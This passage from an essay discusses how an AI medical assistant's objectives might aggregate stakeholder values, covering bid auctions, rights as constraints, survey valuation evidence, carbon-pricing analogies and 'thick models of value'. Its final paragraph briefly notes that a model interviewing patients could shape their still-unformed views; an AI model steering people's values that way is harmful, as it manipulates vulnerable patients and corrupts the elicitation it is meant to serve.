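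Most people would say that the patient has a right to confidentiality and that the members' savings should not count against it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called rights "side constraints", meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not part of the goal. If the patient's loss were $100,000, the calculation would correctly favor confidentiality, but only because the patient had more to lose, not because the patient had a right to it.

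Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to counting every preference. Some people have preferences about how others should live, and Dworkin thought that counting these could deny other people equal respect. For example, a patient might bid to stop the assistant from discussing contraception with anyone else. The operator sees only the size of each bid, so it can't distinguish this bid from an equally large one for shorter answers.

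Patients can waive some rights, for example by agreeing to share their records with a researcher. A mechanism could leave that choice to the patient and keep it out of the auction. Other rights cannot be sold even if the holder is willing. In the United States, for example, it is illegal to sell a kidney.

### Valuations that people have not yet formed

Bidders also need to know what they want. Suppose the network asks patients to bid on whether the assistant should ever bring up stopping treatment. A patient who received a diagnosis yesterday might bid +2. A month later, after talking with family and doctors, the same patient might bid −5. The patient has thought more about the later bid, but it might reflect exhaustion or pressure from relatives. The operator would have to decide which bid to use.

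Economists have tested how well people can value unfamiliar things. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon paid for research on whether surveys could measure the value people place on nature they never use. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They described waste-oil ponds that kill migrating birds and asked how much people would pay to have the ponds covered. Three groups read versions that differed only in the number of birds saved each year.

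| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second survey, about oil spills, 34% of people said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000, but only 3% named $1,000 or more when asked to give their own figure.

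Exxon had a lot to gain from showing that such surveys do not work. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replied that there had been more than 30 tests with separate groups, and blamed the failures on poor survey design. For instance, if a survey describes buying a habitat to protect two species, respondents may realise that this would also protect three others living there. Carson also rechecked a famous claim that people in Toronto would pay "only slightly" more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up the lakes in one small area, and found that the original graph showed a difference of about 50%.

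Carson's reply is a fairly convincing defence of careful surveys. But these tests show only whether people will pay more when they are offered more, and Carson notes that they do not establish how much more. A clearing calculation adds the bids together, so the amounts must be right too.

People also ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) found an average ratio of 3.28 between the two amounts. The gap was larger for public goods than for ordinary private ones, and the use of hypothetical questions did not fully explain it. A later analysis found a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.9 for healthcare.

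If patients and clinicians asked 1.7 times as much to give up X as they would pay to get it, that would be enough to make the hospital's decision depend on which setting the developer started with. Suppose X is already in place, and patients and clinicians would need 6 and 3 to give it up. Their total of 9 is more than the 8 the insurer loses under X, so X stays. If Y were in place instead, they would pay only 3.5 and 1.8 to get X. That total of 5.3 is less than the insurer's 8, so Y stays. This assumes that the insurer gives the same figure either way, since it can calculate its costs.

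Practice may reduce this problem. Tunçel and Hammitt found a smaller gap where people had experience of valuing the good, and in studies whose payment rules rewarded honesty. But patients may bid only once or twice. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults, using real payments, and found that what a person would pay for a lottery was at best weakly correlated with what the same person would accept for it. An operator therefore could not correct for the gap by dividing everyone's figure by the same number.

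### The economist's reply

An economist can accept much of this and still point out that the hospital has to choose. If it says that honesty and kindness have no common measure, but tells the assistant to wait until patients ask for survival figures, it has favoured kindness in that situation. *The Specification Trap* agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that many values have no common measure, but accepts that any system that acts must weight them implicitly, break ties arbitrarily or ask a human. Written principles do not avoid this, because the system still has to decide which one comes first when they conflict.

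Refusing to state the weights can also waste money. Suppose one clinic spends $50,000 on checks that prevent ten harmful answers, while another clinic could prevent a hundred similar ones for the same amount. If the hospital refuses to put a price on patient safety, nobody may notice the difference. Comparing the cost per harmful answer prevented would reveal it, without anyone having to say how much preventing one is worth.

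This is a strong argument for keeping track of what each choice gives up, but a weaker one for believing that people have a hidden scale of value. A single choice between honesty and kindness shows what the hospital did that time, and its next choice may imply a very different weight. An economist would call that inconsistent and want to correct it. Chang could reply that choosing differently the second time is not a mistake when the options are on a par.

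### Pollution that nobody priced

The economist's best example is a harm that has no price, like carbon emissions in Texas. Suppose A's $20 generators in the two-node grid burn coal and emit one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while B's $50 generators burn gas and emit 0.4 tonnes. Suppose also that each tonne does $60 of harm.

| One hour | No carbon charge | Charge of $60 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
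| Output at A | 200 MWh | 0 MWh |
| Output at B | 100 MWh | 300 MWh |
| Cost of generation | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| Emissions | 240 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Harm from emissions | $14,400 | $7,200 |
| Total cost to society | $23,400 | $22,200 |

Without the charge, the operator runs the wrong plants, even though generators make honest offers and it solves its problem perfectly. A charge below $50 a tonne would not change the schedule, because coal would still be cheaper.

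American law on oil spills once had a similar gap. Desvousges and colleagues explain that the 1986 compensation rules counted the value people place on nature they never use only if nobody could measure any value from use. A polluter could therefore owe little for killing birds that nobody hunted or watched. An appeals court rejected that restriction in 1989, which created the demand for flawed surveys like the one about the ponds.

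Developers of an AI system might leave a value out of the auction because it seems too important to price, and then fail to protect it in any other way. The system's objective could omit a patient's trust in medical advice for this reason. People who want to keep a value out of the bids therefore need another way to include it in the objective.

### Rights as limits on the calculation

The reserve requirement in grid markets is a limit that nobody bids on, and its shadow price is the cost of the last unit of protection. A government could treat pollution the same way. If it capped emissions in the two-node grid at 180 tonnes an hour, A and B would each have to change their output by 100 MWh. Generation would cost $3,000 more and emissions would fall by 60 tonnes, so the cap's shadow price would be $50 a tonne.

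An AI objective could take the same form:

$$\max_x \sum_i v_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_k(x) \le c_k \;\text{ for every right } k$$

Here *h* measures how often the system violates a right, and *c* is the most the rules allow. No matter how much the insurer bid for the patient's diagnosis, the assistant could not share it.

Setting *c* to zero would be natural for a right, but no language model is perfectly reliable. A filter that stops the assistant from revealing private information will also refuse some legitimate requests, such as one from a relative with permission to see a patient's records. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs a family $3 in wasted time.

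| Wrongful disclosures per million conversations | Legitimate requests refused | Cost of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | $60,000 |

Cutting disclosures from ten to five costs $1,800 for each one prevented, and cutting them from five to one costs $11,250 each. An economist would say that a hospital that stops at five values a patient's privacy at between $1,800 and $11,250. A defender of rights could answer that accepting occasional failures in a duty is different from selling permission to break it. The distinction seems sound, but the hospital should still know the figures, because it might then decide to pay for a better filter.

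As with grid reserves, the cost of a limit does not show whether the limit is right. Elias and colleagues cite an estimate that the US kidney shortage costs about $3 billion a year, counting only direct savings from transplants. The ban on paying for kidneys causes whatever part of that shortage payments would remove. Someone who sees the ban as a matter of human dignity can accept the estimate and still support the ban, although the cost gives them a reason to look for other ways to increase donations.

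Somebody outside the auction must set the limits, because if bidders could buy a looser limit, they would be trading the right. Legislatures and courts already set limits for medical privacy, and the assistant's developer could adopt their rules. Setting limits is harder where no law applies or where laws differ between countries. Groups would also have an incentive to present their interests as rights, since a limit overrides any bid. If the patients won a right to hear about every treatment and the insurer's members won a right to affordable premiums, there might be no setting that satisfied both.

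Conflicts also arise between rights that almost everyone accepts. Suppose a patient tells the assistant about a plan to kill a former partner. Confidentiality requires the assistant to keep this private, and the partner's right to life requires it to warn someone. When limits conflict on a grid, the operator relaxes one and applies a penalty, such as PJM's $2,000 per megawatt-hour. Applied to rights, that method needs a penalty *M* for each kind of violation. If *p* is the chance that the patient carries out the threat and a warning would prevent it, the assistant should warn someone when

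$$p \times M_{life} > M_{privacy}$$

The penalties are weights, so they bring back the comparison that the limits were meant to avoid. A rule that permits a warning only when the chance of a killing exceeds 5% implies that a death is 20 times as bad as a breach of privacy. Most people would find that ratio far too low, although a defender of the rule could argue that patients would stop confiding in an assistant that reported every dark remark.

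The alternative is a strict order of priority, in which life always comes before privacy. This needs no ratio, but then even a one-in-a-million chance of violence would justify a warning. Limits can keep most rights out of the auction most of the time, but rights that conflict still have to be weighed against each other.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues would replace bids with "thick models of value", which record people's reasons. These models give values a definite structure, much as grammar gives structure to sentences, without specifying in advance which values people should hold.

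Four methods could help a designer decide which values to accept. The first restricts what counts as a value, for example by excluding things people want only as a means to something else. The second counts a norm only if a community follows it in practice. The third tests whether a value holds up from many people's points of view. The fourth accepts a new value only if it improves on an old one, perhaps by correcting an oversight.

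Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a language model to interview people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, because asking for preferences would split people into two camps and asking for principles would produce slogans. People who disagree about abortion may agree on a surprising number of these considerations.

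This approach can also produce options beyond the ones first considered. Edelman and colleagues suggest that when honesty conflicts with tact, a broader value such as respect may explain when each should come first. In the cancer example, respect might lead the assistant to ask how much the patient wants to know before it gives any figures. An auction between volunteering the figures and waiting would not have produced that option.

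The proposal addresses conflicts over resources less fully. Patients, clinicians and the insurer's staff might all agree that the assistant should be honest and compassionate, but mentioning uncovered treatments would still cost the insurer 8. A list of shared values also doesn't show how many hours a nurse should spend checking answers. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

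Somebody also has to control the filters. A designer might exclude an insurer's wish to save money as a mere means to an end, even though the savings could pay for another patient's treatment. Participants could also learn which answers pass, and a drug company's supporters would then only have to say that they care about hope.

Edelman and colleagues warn that when people develop instructions in long conversations with a model, it becomes hard to separate what they want from what the model suggested. The same could happen when a model interviews patients about their values. A patient who has not yet formed a view about stopping treatment would be the most likely to benefit from the interview and the easiest for the model to influence.
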